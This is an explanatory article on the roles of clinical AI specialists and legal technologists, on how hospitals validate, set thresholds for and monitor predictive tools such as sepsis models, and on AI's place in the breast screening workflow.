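# Clinical and Legal Specialists Who Work with AI: Oversight, Liability and Professional Skill

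## What clinical AI specialists and legal technologists do

A clinical AI specialist is a clinician or clinical informatician (someone who works on a hospital's information systems) whose job includes selecting, testing, introducing or monitoring AI tools for patient care. The nearest equivalent in law is the legal technologist, a person with legal knowledge who designs, configures and supervises software, including AI, for legal work. Both groups are small. Far more doctors, nurses and lawyers use AI without such a title, to summarise research, draft letters, read scans or sort documents.

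Most of this work is decision support, in which the software offers a finding, a score or a draft and a professional makes the decision. In autonomous use, the output takes effect without a professional approving that case first. Decision support protects patients and clients only if there is real human oversight, meaning arrangements that let a person understand, check, override or stop an AI system, rather than just sign a form. The Digital Medicine Society's *From Benchmark to Bedside* (2026), written for a meeting of the American Medical Association (AMA), points out that the popular phrase "human in the loop" describes a position in a workflow and does not guarantee the quality of the supervision. Clinicians also need time, information and the authority to override the software, and in many hospitals they do not consistently have them. Without them, a professional's review may do little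 more than determine who is blamed when something goes wrong.

### A day's work in each profession

Karandeep Singh, a kidney specialist, is chief health AI officer at UC San Diego Health. In an interview, Lugo's *Responsible AI in Health Care* (2025), he said he spends his days discussing strategy with the health system's leaders, assessing new AI tools, working on governance, and talking with companies and researchers. He also helps run classes and office hours where staff learn to use the approved AI platforms.

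Some of the job involves working on the model's code. UC San Diego uses a model to forecast how many admitted patients will be waiting in its emergency rooms for a bed over the next ten days. When Singh arrived, the model sometimes predicted a quiet next day that turned out to be busy. As he told Siwicki in *Every year, predictive AI saves 50 lives in two ERs*, he and a data scientist went through the code line by line. Some predictors they expected to find were missing because somebody had removed them as unhelpful. Several had been unhelpful only because the code captured something different from what was described. Over three to five months, this work took the model from version 2 to version 5.1. Singh then had to make sure that the operations staff knew when the model would change and what was different about it.

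Legal technologists spend less time working with code than clinical AI specialists do. Addleshaw Goddard, a British law firm, has advertised for a senior legal technologist to test new and existing tools on legal tasks, support trials, gather lawyers' feedback and track whether people use the tools the firm has bought. The technologist will also help with procurement and contract negotiation, and turn legal know-how into playbooks, checklists, decision trees and AI-supported workflows. Many of these duties involve talking with lawyers about how they work and with the IT, risk and information security teams.

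Mary O'Carroll, who ran legal operations at Google, described what those conversations are like on Stanford Law School's podcast *Legal Engineers*. Her team sat beside the company's lawyers and mapped each existing process, checking, for instance, whether ten people did the same task in ten different ways. Lawyers often arrived asking for a particular tool or report. The team would ask what problem they were trying to solve, because sometimes the solution was to use a different process or drop the task altogether.

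### The roles and their authority

The **chief health AI officer** is the most senior of the clinical posts, and a recent one. UCSF Health, UC Davis Health and UC San Diego Health created versions of it in 2023, according to Healthcare Innovation's *UC San Diego Health Adds Chief Health AI Officer*. The post has no set qualification. In *Accountability for all artificial intelligence used by a health system*, Singh told Siwicki that the holder should understand the basic principles of AI and its clinical use, and know enough informatics to study whether a tool works once it is inside the electronic health record. He said some health systems will hire a clinician with less AI knowledge and others an AI expert with less clinical knowledge, and he considers neither choice wrong.

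Siwicki also asked whom Singh would report to. Singh explained how the post had grown out of hiring talks for the system's innovation centre, but named no one. He said that without independent checks of what vendors supply, it becomes very difficult to discuss which tools to keep and which to "turn off", but he was less clear about how a tool would be stopped. The role he described is to provide evidence for these decisions, which falls short of a personal veto. UC San Diego also has a Health AI Committee that governs AI across the system. Singh's main argument for the post is that many people in a hospital understand part of an AI-driven workflow, but nobody is responsible for all of it.

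**Physician informaticists** are doctors who spend some of their time on the health record and its built-in decision support. They are usually on the team of a chief medical information officer (CMIO), the doctor in charge of a hospital's clinical software. Formal training covers health information technology, data exchange between systems and the introduction of decision support, and doctors can gain board certification in the field. Others learn through "physician builder" programmes, in which clinicians configure the software themselves. Becker's Hospital Review's *Who will lead hospitals into the age of AI?* describes physician builders at Parkview Health in Indiana who already adjust the AI tools of Epic, a large supplier of health records. Informaticists exert influence through governance committees, and none of the hospital leaders in that article gives an informaticist the power to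 switch a tool off alone.

The **physician-algorithm specialist**, still mostly a proposed role, is a doctor who would advise colleagues on which model suits a patient and how far to trust its output. Mahajan and Bates (2025), in *Clinical artificial intelligence*, compare the work to a consultation with a radiologist or pathologist. The training they list includes judging how well a model performs in different populations, watching for drift (a decline in performance as patients or data change), handling planned updates and explaining risk to patients. A 2024 review, *Understanding and training for the impact of large language models*, separates the baseline skills every clinician needs from those of an "AI Specialist-Clinician", who would understand how the models are built.

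The proposals differ most in how much authority they give the specialist. In one, the specialist would work like a hospital pharmacist, keeping an approved list of models, withholding each tool until it worked on local patients, and retiring it when it stopped working, all within a strategy set by the chief health AI officer. *A distributed approach to the regulation of clinical AI*, from 2022, goes further and calls for a new medical specialty with its own hospital department and "ultimate accountability" for deployment, which is more power than any practising specialist described here holds.

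Addleshaw Goddard asks its legal technologist to have an undergraduate degree or equivalent experience, a track record in legal technology, skill with Microsoft's workflow tools and some web coding ability, but does not ask for a law degree. The post is in the Practice Innovation group, part of the firm's innovation and legal technology team. The technologist will contribute to decisions about the firm's tools and support their governance, but the job description does not include authority to halt the use of a tool.

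**Legal engineer.** The title misleads people because "engineer" here refers to re-engineering a process. The podcast's host remembered meeting a legal engineer who had been a paralegal. O'Carroll traces the title to Ironclad, a contract software company whose legal engineers sat with customers' legal teams and fitted the product to their work. Chaudhry (2026), a legal engineer at the law firm Simmons & Simmons, traces the idea back further in *The rise of the Legal Engineer*, to Richard Susskind's "legal knowledge engineer" of the 1980s. Chaudhry describes the job as mainly translating between lawyers and technologists, and says people enter it from legal practice, legal operations and vendors.

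Where legal engineers report depends on the employer. O'Carroll would put them under legal operations, the business side of a company's legal department. In law firms they may work closer to the cases. Colleen Nihill, chief AI and knowledge management officer at Morgan Lewis, sees them working beside attorneys on client matters (*Demand for Legal Engineers Skyrockets in the AI Age*, 2026). The authority to stop a tool that Chaudhry describes comes early, when legal engineers decide which legal work depends too much on judgement to be turned into a product. Tools also need maintenance after launch, and O'Carroll warns that teams can now release workflows faster than they can maintain them.

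### The professionals who simply use AI

Most doctors and lawyers who rely on AI will never hold one of these posts. The American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026) drew responses from 1,692 US physicians in January and February. Its headline figure of 81% covers "awareness or use" of AI in their practice, while 72% had built at least one use into their work, up from 48% in 2024. The most common use was summarizing research and standards of care, at 39%, up from 13%. Only 17% used AI to assist with diagnosis.

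Training has not kept up. Among physicians who answered a question about AI training, 27% had received none from any source, and only 11% of those with some training had received "a lot".

Lawyers have adopted AI at a similar pace. The State Bar of Texas reported in *Texas attorneys AI use more than doubled since 2024* (2026) that 62% of attorneys used AI, up from 30% two years before. Bloomberg Law's *83% of Lawyers Use AI But Efficiency Gains Lag* (2026) bases its 83% figure on responses from more than 700 lawyers. In Law360's *What Attorneys Really Think About AI* (2026), 70% of law-firm attorneys said they used AI at least once a week. These surveys asked different groups of lawyers different questions, so the gaps between their figures mean little. Among firms with at least 500 attorneys, all 40 that gave details of their technology for Bloomberg Law's *Law Firms Adopt AI Tools at Unheard-Of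 Pace as Enthusiasm Grows* (2026) used legal-specific AI tools in 2025.

Doctors and lawyers owe professional duties whether they specialise in AI or only use it. A doctor owes the patient careful treatment, and a lawyer owes the client competent work and the court honesty. Both hold licences that a regulator can take away, while software has no licence and owes no such duties. The Digital Medicine Society notes that legal and professional standards still make the physician responsible for a clinical decision, even when AI has informed it, though liability for any resulting harm is a separate and more complicated question. A legal technologist who is not a lawyer works under the duties of the firm and its lawyers. The person who answers for a tool's output in a particular case may therefore not be the one who chose and tested it, and depends heavily on that work having been done well.

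### Four kinds of tool

*Image detection* software looks for signs of disease in scans, slides and photographs. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, when laboratory tests were scarce, UC San Diego ran an algorithm that looked for the disease on chest X-rays. It flagged one emergency patient, staff isolated the patient, and a test confirmed the infection several days later. Imaging products make up 1,039 of the more than 1,300 AI medical devices that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has authorised, according to Applied Radiation Oncology's *Radiology AI Tools Dominate Latest FDA Device Approvals* (2026). Authorisation allows companies to sell these products, but the count does not measure how many hospitals use them or how often.

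*Risk scores and triage tools* estimate how likely a patient is to deteriorate, or rank patients by urgency. UC San Diego's model, for example, alerts emergency room nurses when a patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, looks high. The team that introduced the model also studied its effect, and credits it with saving about 50 lives a year across two emergency rooms.

In 2024, 71% of US hospitals used predictive AI inside the health record, up from 66% in 2023, according to *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI* (2025) from ASTP, the US health department's technology policy office. ASTP counts any statistical or machine-learning model that classifies people or gives them a risk score. Healthcare Dive reported from the same data that 81% of urban hospitals and 56% of rural ones used such tools.

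*LLM assistants* run on large language models, AI systems trained on text to write replies to requests. When a patient writes to a doctor at UC San Diego, the doctor can edit an AI draft and send it with a note that software wrote part of the message. Replying this way unexpectedly took longer, but clinicians found it less of a burden than starting from a blank page. *Half of US hospitals to adopt generative AI by end of 2025*, in Becker's Hospital Review, reports that 31.5% of hospitals had generative AI in the health record and another 24.7% planned to within a year. That survey is now old for such a fast-moving field. Among Texas lawyers who use AI, 63% use ChatGPT, a general-purpose assistant, and 30% use Westlaw/CoCounsel, the most popular tool made for lawyers.

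*Document classifiers* sort large collections of files. In a lawsuit, each side may have to hand over the relevant documents it holds, a stage that US lawyers call discovery, and there can be millions of files to sort. Lawyers mark a sample as relevant or irrelevant, and the classifier uses those decisions to score the rest. Good adoption figures are hard to find. LawSites' *Legal industry reaches AI tipping point* (2026) cites a vendor's report that 19% of lawyers who use generative AI review documents with it and 11% review discovery material, but those figures exclude the older classifiers, which are not generative.

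### How to measure accuracy

Image detectors, risk scores and document classifiers all divide items into two groups, so the same arithmetic works for all three. The invented counts below could describe 1,000 patients, 100 of whom have a disease, or 1,000 documents, 100 of which matter to a lawsuit.

| | True case, or relevant document | No disease, or irrelevant document | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
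| Tool flags it | 80 | 90 | 170 |
| Tool clears it | 20 | 810 | 830 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

- **Sensitivity** is the share of true cases that the tool finds: 80 of 100, or 80%. In document review the same figure is **recall**.
- **Specificity** is the share of items without the condition that the tool correctly clears: 810 of 900, or 90%.
- **Positive predictive value** is the share of flagged items that are true cases: 80 of 170, or 47%. Lawyers call it **precision**.
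- **Negative predictive value** is the share of cleared items that really are clear: 810 of 830, or about 98%.

Positive predictive value depends on how common the condition is. Suppose only 10 of the 1,000 patients are ill and the tool keeps the same sensitivity and specificity. It now flags 8 sick people and 99 healthy ones, so fewer than one alert in thirteen is correct. A hospital that buys the tool based on results from a clinic where the condition is more common will get many more false alarms than it expected.

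An accuracy figure can be misleading on its own. The tool in the table is right about 890 of 1,000 items, or 89%, but a useless program that cleared every item would score 90%. Singh reports more than 90% accuracy for an LLM tool at UC San Diego that reads patient notes and judges whether care met a quality measure. Before relying on that tool, one would also want to know its sensitivity.

Low sensitivity is also the hardest error for a reviewer to correct. Someone who checks the 170 flagged items can throw out the 90 false alarms, provided they resist automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. But the 20 missed cases never reach the reviewer unless somebody samples the 830 items that the tool cleared, or the clinician spots them independently. The share of missed cases can be large. Epic's sepsis model missed two-thirds of the cases it was supposed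 to predict, a sensitivity of about one-third, according to *Artificial Intelligence Algorithms in Health Care* (2023).

The typical failure in free text from an LLM is hallucination, which means stating something false or invented as fact, such as citing a court case that does not exist. Nothing in the text distinguishes invented statements from accurate ones, so the reader has to check each claim that matters against a source. This checking can take up the time that the draft saved.

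### Does the work need a dedicated role?

Mahajan and Bates argue that medicine probably needs a specialty in AI, just as imaging gave rise to radiology and molecular tests to clinical genetics. AI poses an added difficulty because a model can change after a hospital buys it. In their example, a doctor has to choose between lung cancer prediction models, where one does best with genetic data, another with scans and a third only in certain groups of patients. They reason that not every physician will be able to judge a complex model, just as not every physician interprets biopsies. The AMA's training figures lend this some support, but they would equally support teaching all physicians more about AI, which 92% of the surveyed physicians said they wanted.

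The sceptics of new AI roles in Becker's Hospital Review broadly prefer more teaching. Deepti Pandita, CMIO at University of California Irvine Health, would rather train the leaders she has than create new roles. Neal Chawla at WakeMed in North Carolina is placing informaticists, not AI specialists, in every specialty because he wants solid practical informatics first. Benjamin Slovis of Temple University Hospital puts mentorship and board certification ahead of new titles. The Digital Medicine Society's *Defining the Physician's Role in the Digital and AI Era of Medicine* presents an AMA framework that lists responsible stewardship of technology among five enduring duties of physicians in general, which implies that a hospital cannot leave that responsibility entirely to one expert.

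Money limits which specialists health systems can hire. John Potts of Main Line Health in Pennsylvania sees a clear need for physician-algorithm specialists but accepts that smaller systems may never afford them. Bonnie Boles of Tanner Health in Georgia wants one chief AI officer who understands healthcare, because her hospitals cannot employ teams of AI scientists. The smallest hospitals may not be able to afford either role. Yet half of critical access hospitals, which are small and far from any other hospital, already used predictive AI in 2024, and somebody there has to notice when it goes wrong.

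Nobody in this debate offers a comparison of patient outcomes in hospitals with and without such a specialist. The nearest evidence is the sepsis model at UC San Diego, which gives some support to both sides. The health system began using the model in 2018, five years before it created the post of chief health AI officer, so the title was not essential. But people with both clinical and statistical skill had to design and carry out a study of the rollout, and a hospital without such people could have installed the same software and never known whether it helped. Nationally, ASTP found that most hospitals evaluated at least some of their predictive models for accuracy and bias, but fewer evaluated most or all of them. Three-quarters said that several entities were accountable for the evaluation, which is close to the problem Singh wants one person to fix. The case for assigning the work to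 a named person, with time to do it, is therefore much stronger than the case for a new medical specialty. Mahajan and Bates themselves leave open whether the role becomes a specialty or a track within clinical informatics.

Lawyers disagree more about the title "legal engineer" than about the work. In Law360's *AI Boom Gives Rise To In-House Legal Engineers*, Elly Meenan, who runs a legal operations job board, defines a legal engineer as someone who can map a process and then build the solution. Adina Newman, an attorney who advises legal teams on AI, thinks the title would only add confusion inside companies because it suggests that legal engineers might not be attorneys. O'Carroll calls hiring one "a no-brainer investment" but suspects that many legal departments lack the budget.

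Claims of soaring demand warrant some caution because most come from people with something to sell. O'Carroll heads a consultancy that supplies such staff, and Meenan works for an AI vendor. Legora, another vendor, advertised a legal engineer post at up to $325,000, but one software company's offer is very weak evidence about law firms or legal departments. Matt Wheatley, of the legal recruitment company Priori, had recently seen more requests from companies, though not "a deluge". Law360 could not find out how many in-house teams have a legal engineer, and several heads of legal departments told its reporter they were unfamiliar with the role.

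## Testing a clinical tool before adoption and monitoring it in use

Local validation means testing a tool on a hospital's own patients and records before staff rely on it. A careful hospital first writes down which decision the tool should change and asks the developer for performance data. It then tests the tool on past cases, runs it silently alongside normal care, sets an alert threshold and releases the tool in stages. After release, it monitors the tool and withdraws it if it fails. Bedside review cannot replace this work. A nurse who sees one alert at a time cannot notice that the software misses two-thirds of cases or underrates the needs of one group of patients, because those errors appear only when somebody adds up the results.

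### The decision and the developer's evidence

A hospital planning to use a tool that predicts sepsis has to decide who will receive the alert, what that person will do about it and how quickly. It also has to establish what happens to the same patients now. Staff may tolerate a fairly high share of false alarms if an alert only sends a nurse to look at a patient, but they should not if it starts a course of antibiotics. The intended response also determines the period over which a prediction has to come true, which might be a few hours for a bedside check and the whole stay for a watchlist.

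Regulatory authorisation does not show whether a tool will help with a particular clinical decision. The Digital Medicine Society points out that authorisation establishes safety and performance at one point in time, usually before widespread use. HealthDay (2026) reported that Rawan Abulibdeh and colleagues looked for trials of 1,357 FDA-cleared AI devices and could link only 2.5% of the devices to registered prospective trials. Researchers had evaluated just three of the devices for clinical effectiveness.

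Developers usually summarise accuracy as the area under the curve, or AUC. This is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen patient who develops the condition a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who does not, so 0.5 is no better than a coin toss and 1 is perfect. The curve plots sensitivity against the false alarm rate (1 minus specificity) at every possible threshold. Because the AUC covers all thresholds at once, a hospital cannot tell from it how many false alarms to expect at the threshold it will use. *Transforming sepsis management* (2025) therefore calls for sensitivity and positive predictive value at the alert threshold as well. A buyer also needs to know who the test patients were, how the results varied between groups, and exactly how the developer defined the outcome.

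### Why published accuracy may not carry over

A new hospital's patients may be sicker or healthier than those in the model's training data. Its records may differ too, since hospitals order blood tests at different times and code the same illness differently. The third problem is the label, the outcome that developers train the model to predict. Developers often have to use whatever outcome the records contain, which can be a poor substitute for what clinicians care about.

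Epic developed its first sepsis model on 405,000 patient encounters and reported an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83. Hundreds of US hospitals installed it. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested it at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's health system. An external validation tests a model on patients whose data the developer did not use. The researchers reviewed 38,455 past hospital stays by 27,697 adults between December 2018 and October 2019, compared the model's scores with which patients developed sepsis, and found an AUC of 0.63.

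Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the stays, or 7%. At the threshold the team examined, the software raised alerts in 6,971 stays and missed 1,709 of the sepsis cases. It correctly flagged the other 843, giving a sensitivity of 33%, a specificity of about 83% and a positive predictive value of 12%. The correct alerts were often of little use because clinicians were already treating the patient. The software flagged only 183 patients with sepsis, 7% of the total, who had not received timely antibiotics.

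Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, later became UC San Diego's chief health AI officer. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, he blamed the labels used to train the model. Epic had identified sepsis partly from billing codes, which vary between hospitals, and had dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, for instance by ordering antibiotics. The model had therefore learned to predict when clinicians would recognise sepsis. When the Michigan team excluded scores from after a clinician had intervened, much of the apparent accuracy disappeared.

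Singh criticized Epic for using a definition that meant little to patients, not for getting its analysis wrong. Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* reports Epic's reply that a higher threshold would suit attending physicians and nurses because it would reduce false positives. A higher threshold would do that, but it can only lower sensitivity, which was already low at 33%, and it leaves the AUC unchanged.

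The AUC of Epic's sepsis model ranged from 0.47 to 0.83 across several external validations, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026), so one hospital's poor result was probably not just bad luck. The lowest figure is slightly worse than chance, and the highest is as good as Epic's best figure. A hospital could not have predicted its own result from any published average.

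### When cost stands in for need

A model can also be accurate when its label, the outcome it is trained to predict, is badly chosen. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) audited a commercial model that health systems used to choose patients for care-management programmes. These programmes give people with complex illnesses extra help, such as dedicated nurses and more primary care appointments. At the hospital in the study, the system automatically identified patients for the programme if their risk score was above the 97th percentile. It referred those above the 55th to their primary care doctor, who considered whether to enrol them.

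The researchers examined records from 2013 to 2015 for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients. At the 97th percentile of scores, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients 3.8, so Black patients had to be sicker to get the same score. The researchers then simulated a fairer selection by replacing healthier White patients above the cutoff with sicker Black patients below it, until Black and White patients at the cutoff were equally ill. This raised the share of Black patients among those automatically identified from 17.7% to 46.5%.

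The model did not use race. Its developer had trained it to predict the next year's medical costs, on the assumption that expensive patients need help. But care for Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than care for White patients with the same number of chronic conditions, probably because of barriers to getting care and differences in how the health system treated them. The cost predictions were about equally accurate for both groups, so a hospital that checked only their accuracy would have approved the model.

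Doctors' review left most of the bias in place. Black patients made up 19.2% of those enrolled. They would have made up 18.3% if the programme had drawn patients at random from each level of risk score, and 26.9% if it had taken those with the worst predicted health at each level. Other factors, such as where a patient lived, also affected enrolment, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the doctors' judgement.

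Changing the label worked much better. After the manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients nationally and found the same bias, the researchers and the company replaced cost with an index that combined cost and health. The excess of chronic conditions among Black patients at the same score then fell by 84%. This result came from stored data, and the company had not yet released the change when the audit was published.

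### Past cases, then a silent trial

In the hospital's own first test, staff run the tool on old records, giving it only the information available at the time, and compare its output with an outcome that clinicians accept. Ideally, somebody reads a sample of charts to check that the outcome is right. The team should also split the results by age, sex, race and hospital site.

Measuring how well a tool detects a rare condition requires a large sample. If a condition affects 1% of patients, a sample of 1,000 will include about ten who have it. If the tool finds eight of them, its measured sensitivity is 80%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 44% to 97%, which is too wide for a hospital to choose responsibly between two products.

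Old records also arrive complete, whereas live data can be late, missing or in a different format. The next step is therefore a silent trial, also called shadow mode, in which the tool runs on current patients but the treating staff do not see its output. *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* (2026) describes a silent trial at Great Ormond Street, a children's hospital in London, of a model that predicts length of stay. The model ran on 1,052 admissions over six months, and the team compared its predictions with the real outcomes month by month. In *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* (2026), an NHS evaluation of chest X-ray software used the results of its silent trial to choose the software's settings and prepare the formal safety case.

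Hiding the output from staff also keeps it from biasing the measured accuracy. A common research definition counts a patient as having sepsis only if staff ordered both a body-fluid culture and antibiotics. If doctors can see the alerts, some will order both because of an alert, and the alert will then look correct. Early treatment can also prevent the predicted event and make a good alert look false.

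*The silent trial* (2022), which tested a model for kidney obstruction, lists the resources a silent trial needs: enough patients to finish in a reasonable time, staff with AI expertise, data storage and a clinical champion who can secure funding. The study's outcome was whether a child had surgery, which depends partly on the surgeon's judgement, so even a well-run silent trial can test a model against an unreliable outcome. A silent trial also cannot show how clinicians will respond to the model's output.

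Silent trials have spread faster than agreement on how to run them. A review published in February 2026 found wide variation in methods and no formal guidelines, according to Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026). Some trials reported measures with no clinical use, and others gave no detail on how the model performed in a clinical setting. An international group that includes Singh, McCradden, London and colleagues (2025) is developing guidance, and McCradden would like silent trials to become mandatory.

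### Setting the alert threshold

Most risk tools produce a score, and the hospital decides how high it must be to trigger an alert. A lower threshold finds more true cases and adds false alarms. The positive predictive value also depends on prevalence, the share of patients who have the condition:

PPV = (sensitivity × prevalence) / (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

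For the tool in the earlier example, with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%, the formula gives 0.08 / (0.08 + 0.09), or 47%, at a prevalence of 10%, and 0.008 / (0.008 + 0.099), or 7.5%, at 1%. The number of false alerts hardly changes, but staff see about twelve for each true alert at 1% prevalence, compared with about one at 10%. To reach 47% at the lower prevalence without losing sensitivity, the tool would need a specificity of about 99.1%.

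Epic's second sepsis model, released in 2022, shows how much this varies between hospitals. Epic changed the statistical method and the definition of sepsis, and let each hospital tune the model on its own past patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) followed 227,091 hospital encounters at four US health systems after they introduced the model. For each system, the researchers found the score, on a scale of 0 to 100, at which the model caught 60% of sepsis cases.

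| Health system | Encounters with sepsis | AUC | Threshold for 60% sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 4.1% | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 6.4% | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 3.5% | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 1.8% | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

A hospital that copied another's threshold could end up far from the sensitivity it wanted. The table also shows that the AUC alone doesn't determine what share of alerts are correct. MetroHealth had the highest AUC, but a smaller share of its alerts were correct than in Oregon, where sepsis was more than three times as common.

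The new model is clearly better than the old one, which ran in the background at the same four systems and had AUCs of 0.65 to 0.84. At the same sensitivity, 7% to 14% of the old model's alerts were correct. The 60% figure for the new model somewhat overstates the share of sepsis cases it catches. The researchers left out patients who met the sepsis criteria in their first hour without a blood count, because the developer considers the scores unreliable then. At Michigan these patients made up 30% of sepsis cases, so the model caught closer to 42% of all cases there. The study did not test whether the model saves lives. As of August 2025, more than 100 organisations were still using the original version.

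The period over which alerts are judged matters as much as the score. Staff would have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts to catch one case of sepsis that would begin within 12 hours, compared with 4 to 8 to catch one at any point in the hospital stay. An alert with those odds may be good enough to put a patient on a watchlist but far too weak to justify treatment by itself. Hospitals can also silence repeat alerts for a set time after the first, such as eight hours. In the researchers' simulation, this greatly reduced the number of alerts, but the remaining alerts were no more likely to be correct.

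### Release, monitoring and withdrawal

Releasing a tool one ward at a time limits the harm from a mistake and leaves other wards for comparison. It also shows whether people use the tool. The Digital Medicine Society estimates that about 60% of clinical AI pilots never reach sustained use. Poor model accuracy is rarely the only reason. Tools that need manual data entry or disrupt established routines also often fail.

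This is also the first chance to find out whether patients benefit. Sánchez (2026) argues in *Augmentation or erosion?* that a model's accuracy is not enough to establish a benefit, and that researchers should measure how clinicians perform with and without the model. Few hospitals can run a randomised trial as large as MASAI, a Swedish study of AI in breast screening, but many could choose at random which wards start using a tool first.

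Performance can then drift. One COVID-19 diagnostic model had an AUC of about 0.70 over its first 19 weeks in use, but the figure moved between 0.66 and 0.74 from one part of that period to another, according to *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration* (2026). Nobody on a ward would notice a change of that size. Yang, Liu and Liu (2026), in *A Futures Framework for Clinical AI Governance*, argue that incident reports are poorly suited to finding gradual decline, because they depend on a recognisable event. Somebody has to look at the figures on a schedule. One reasonable way to divide the work is this:

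| What to monitor | What a change may mean | Who acts first |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts per 100 patients | A broken data feed, a new test code or a different mix of patients | Informatics team |
| Overrides | Too many false alarms, or staff who have stopped reading the alerts | Clinical lead for the ward |
| Missed cases | Falling sensitivity | Clinical AI specialist, with clinicians who review the charts |
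| Results by patient group | Bias, or a label that suits some groups badly | AI governance committee |
| Software updates | A new version that needs a new threshold | Clinical AI specialist, who repeats the test on past cases |

Missed cases take the most effort to count, because staff have to start from the patients who turned out to have the condition and check whether the tool flagged them. Override rates are easy to collect but hard to interpret, because a low rate can mean that the alerts are good or that people accept them without thinking. Someone therefore needs to check a sample of alerts against what happened to the patients.

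*Clinical Domain* (2026), part of a guide for academic medical centres, advises hospitals to decide before launch how much decline in a tool's performance they will accept and how they will respond to a larger one. They could recalibrate the model, suspend it, take the problem to the vendor or retire it. The vendor contract should also provide for monitoring. These plans help little unless a named person can order the suspension and the ward has another way of working. Wong and colleagues would have preferred to test both versions silently side by side at the four health systems in the second sepsis study, but the hospitals already depended on sepsis alerts for care. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* (2026) reviewed the research and found many calls for clear ownership and rules for decommissioning, but few studies of how organisations monitor or retire their models.

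### How many hospitals do this

In 2024, 82% of US hospitals that used predictive AI had evaluated at least some of it for accuracy, 74% had checked for bias and 79% had monitored it after introduction, according to ASTP survey data reported by Healthcare Dive. Fewer hospitals had evaluated most of their models. *Adoption of Machine Learning in US Hospital Electronic Health Record Systems* (2025) puts the share at 70.7% for accuracy, up from 62.6% in 2023, and 56.9% for bias, up from 45%. It also reports that 58.1% monitored models after introduction, apparently again counting only hospitals that did so for most of their models.

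These are hospitals' own reports, and they give little information about the quality of the evaluations. Everson, Nong and Richwine (2025) explain in *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* that the survey asked hospitals what proportion of their predictive AI they had evaluated on local data. A quick check on a few dozen patients could therefore count the same as a six-month silent trial.

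The questions also covered only predictive AI, and generative AI has since become more common in hospitals. *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) reports that 77% of hospitals used generative AI and 69% used predictive AI in the 2025 round of the survey. The most common use of either kind, at 73%, was software that listens to a consultation and drafts the clinical note. Richwine and colleagues expect the speed of adoption to make it harder for hospitals to establish good practice and effective governance.

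## Using AI to read images and set priorities

Once a hospital has tested an image-reading tool, it has to decide when staff will see the output. Radiologists can see the software's findings before, during or after their own reading of a scan. The software can also run in the background, determining how many people look at a scan or how soon. This choice affects which mistakes a professional can catch.

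Most of the best research comes from breast screening. Many European programmes use double reading, in which two radiologists examine every mammogram (an X-ray of the breast) and call the woman back for more tests if they suspect cancer.

### Where AI can enter the workflow

| Role of the AI | What the human still sees | Error that becomes more likely |
|---|---|---|
| First reader | Every scan, with the AI's marks already on it | The radiologist accepts a false mark or overlooks a cancer that the AI missed |
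| Independent second or third reader | Every scan, without the AI result; disagreements go to a later discussion | The discussion panel dismisses a correct AI finding |
| Simultaneous marker | The scan or live video, with marks on suspicious areas | The doctor acts on harmless findings or pays less attention to unmarked areas |
| Sorter that sets the number of readers | Every scan, but only one person sees those with low scores | A cancer with a low score loses its second chance of being found |
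| Sorter that reorders the queue | Every scan, eventually | An urgent patient with a low score waits longer |

*Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues, 2026) tested AI as a first reader on old mammograms from 220 women, 85 of whom had cancer. Four radiologists acted as second readers, reviewing marks made by either another radiologist or a commercial AI tool. Their final decisions were correct 80.8% of the time after an AI reading and 85.0% after a human one, mainly because the software marked more healthy tissue as suspicious. The researchers estimated that in an ordinary screening population, radiologists would call back 208 of every 1,000 women after an AI first reading, compared with 168 after a human one.

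The radiologists were about twice as likely to correct a wrong first reading when it came from the AI as when it came from a person. They also corrected more errors when they knew which of the two had made the first reading. Across both kinds of first reader, they were better at rejecting false alarms (193 of 394) than at finding missed cancers (20 of 52). The sample contained far more cancer than a real clinic would see, and no patient's care depended on the answers, so these rates may not hold in practice.

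An independent AI reader avoids influencing the radiologists' first judgement. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes the ScreenTrustCAD study, in which two radiologists read each scan without seeing the AI result. Any scan that the AI scored above a set threshold went to a consensus meeting, even if neither radiologist had flagged it. This saves no reading time if two people still examine every scan, but a programme can save time by replacing one radiologist with AI. Studies in Sweden and Hungary found 4% to 5% more cancers with AI and one radiologist than with ordinary double reading, according to Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025) in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening*.

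More radical sorting would leave some scans with no human reader. *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening* (Yao and Chae, 2026) discusses a Norwegian study of 30,724 past examinations in which only scans that the AI rated as high risk would have gone to a radiologist. This would have cut human reading by about 70%, but it would also have missed 2.7% of the cancers that screening had found, with no radiologist able to correct those misses.

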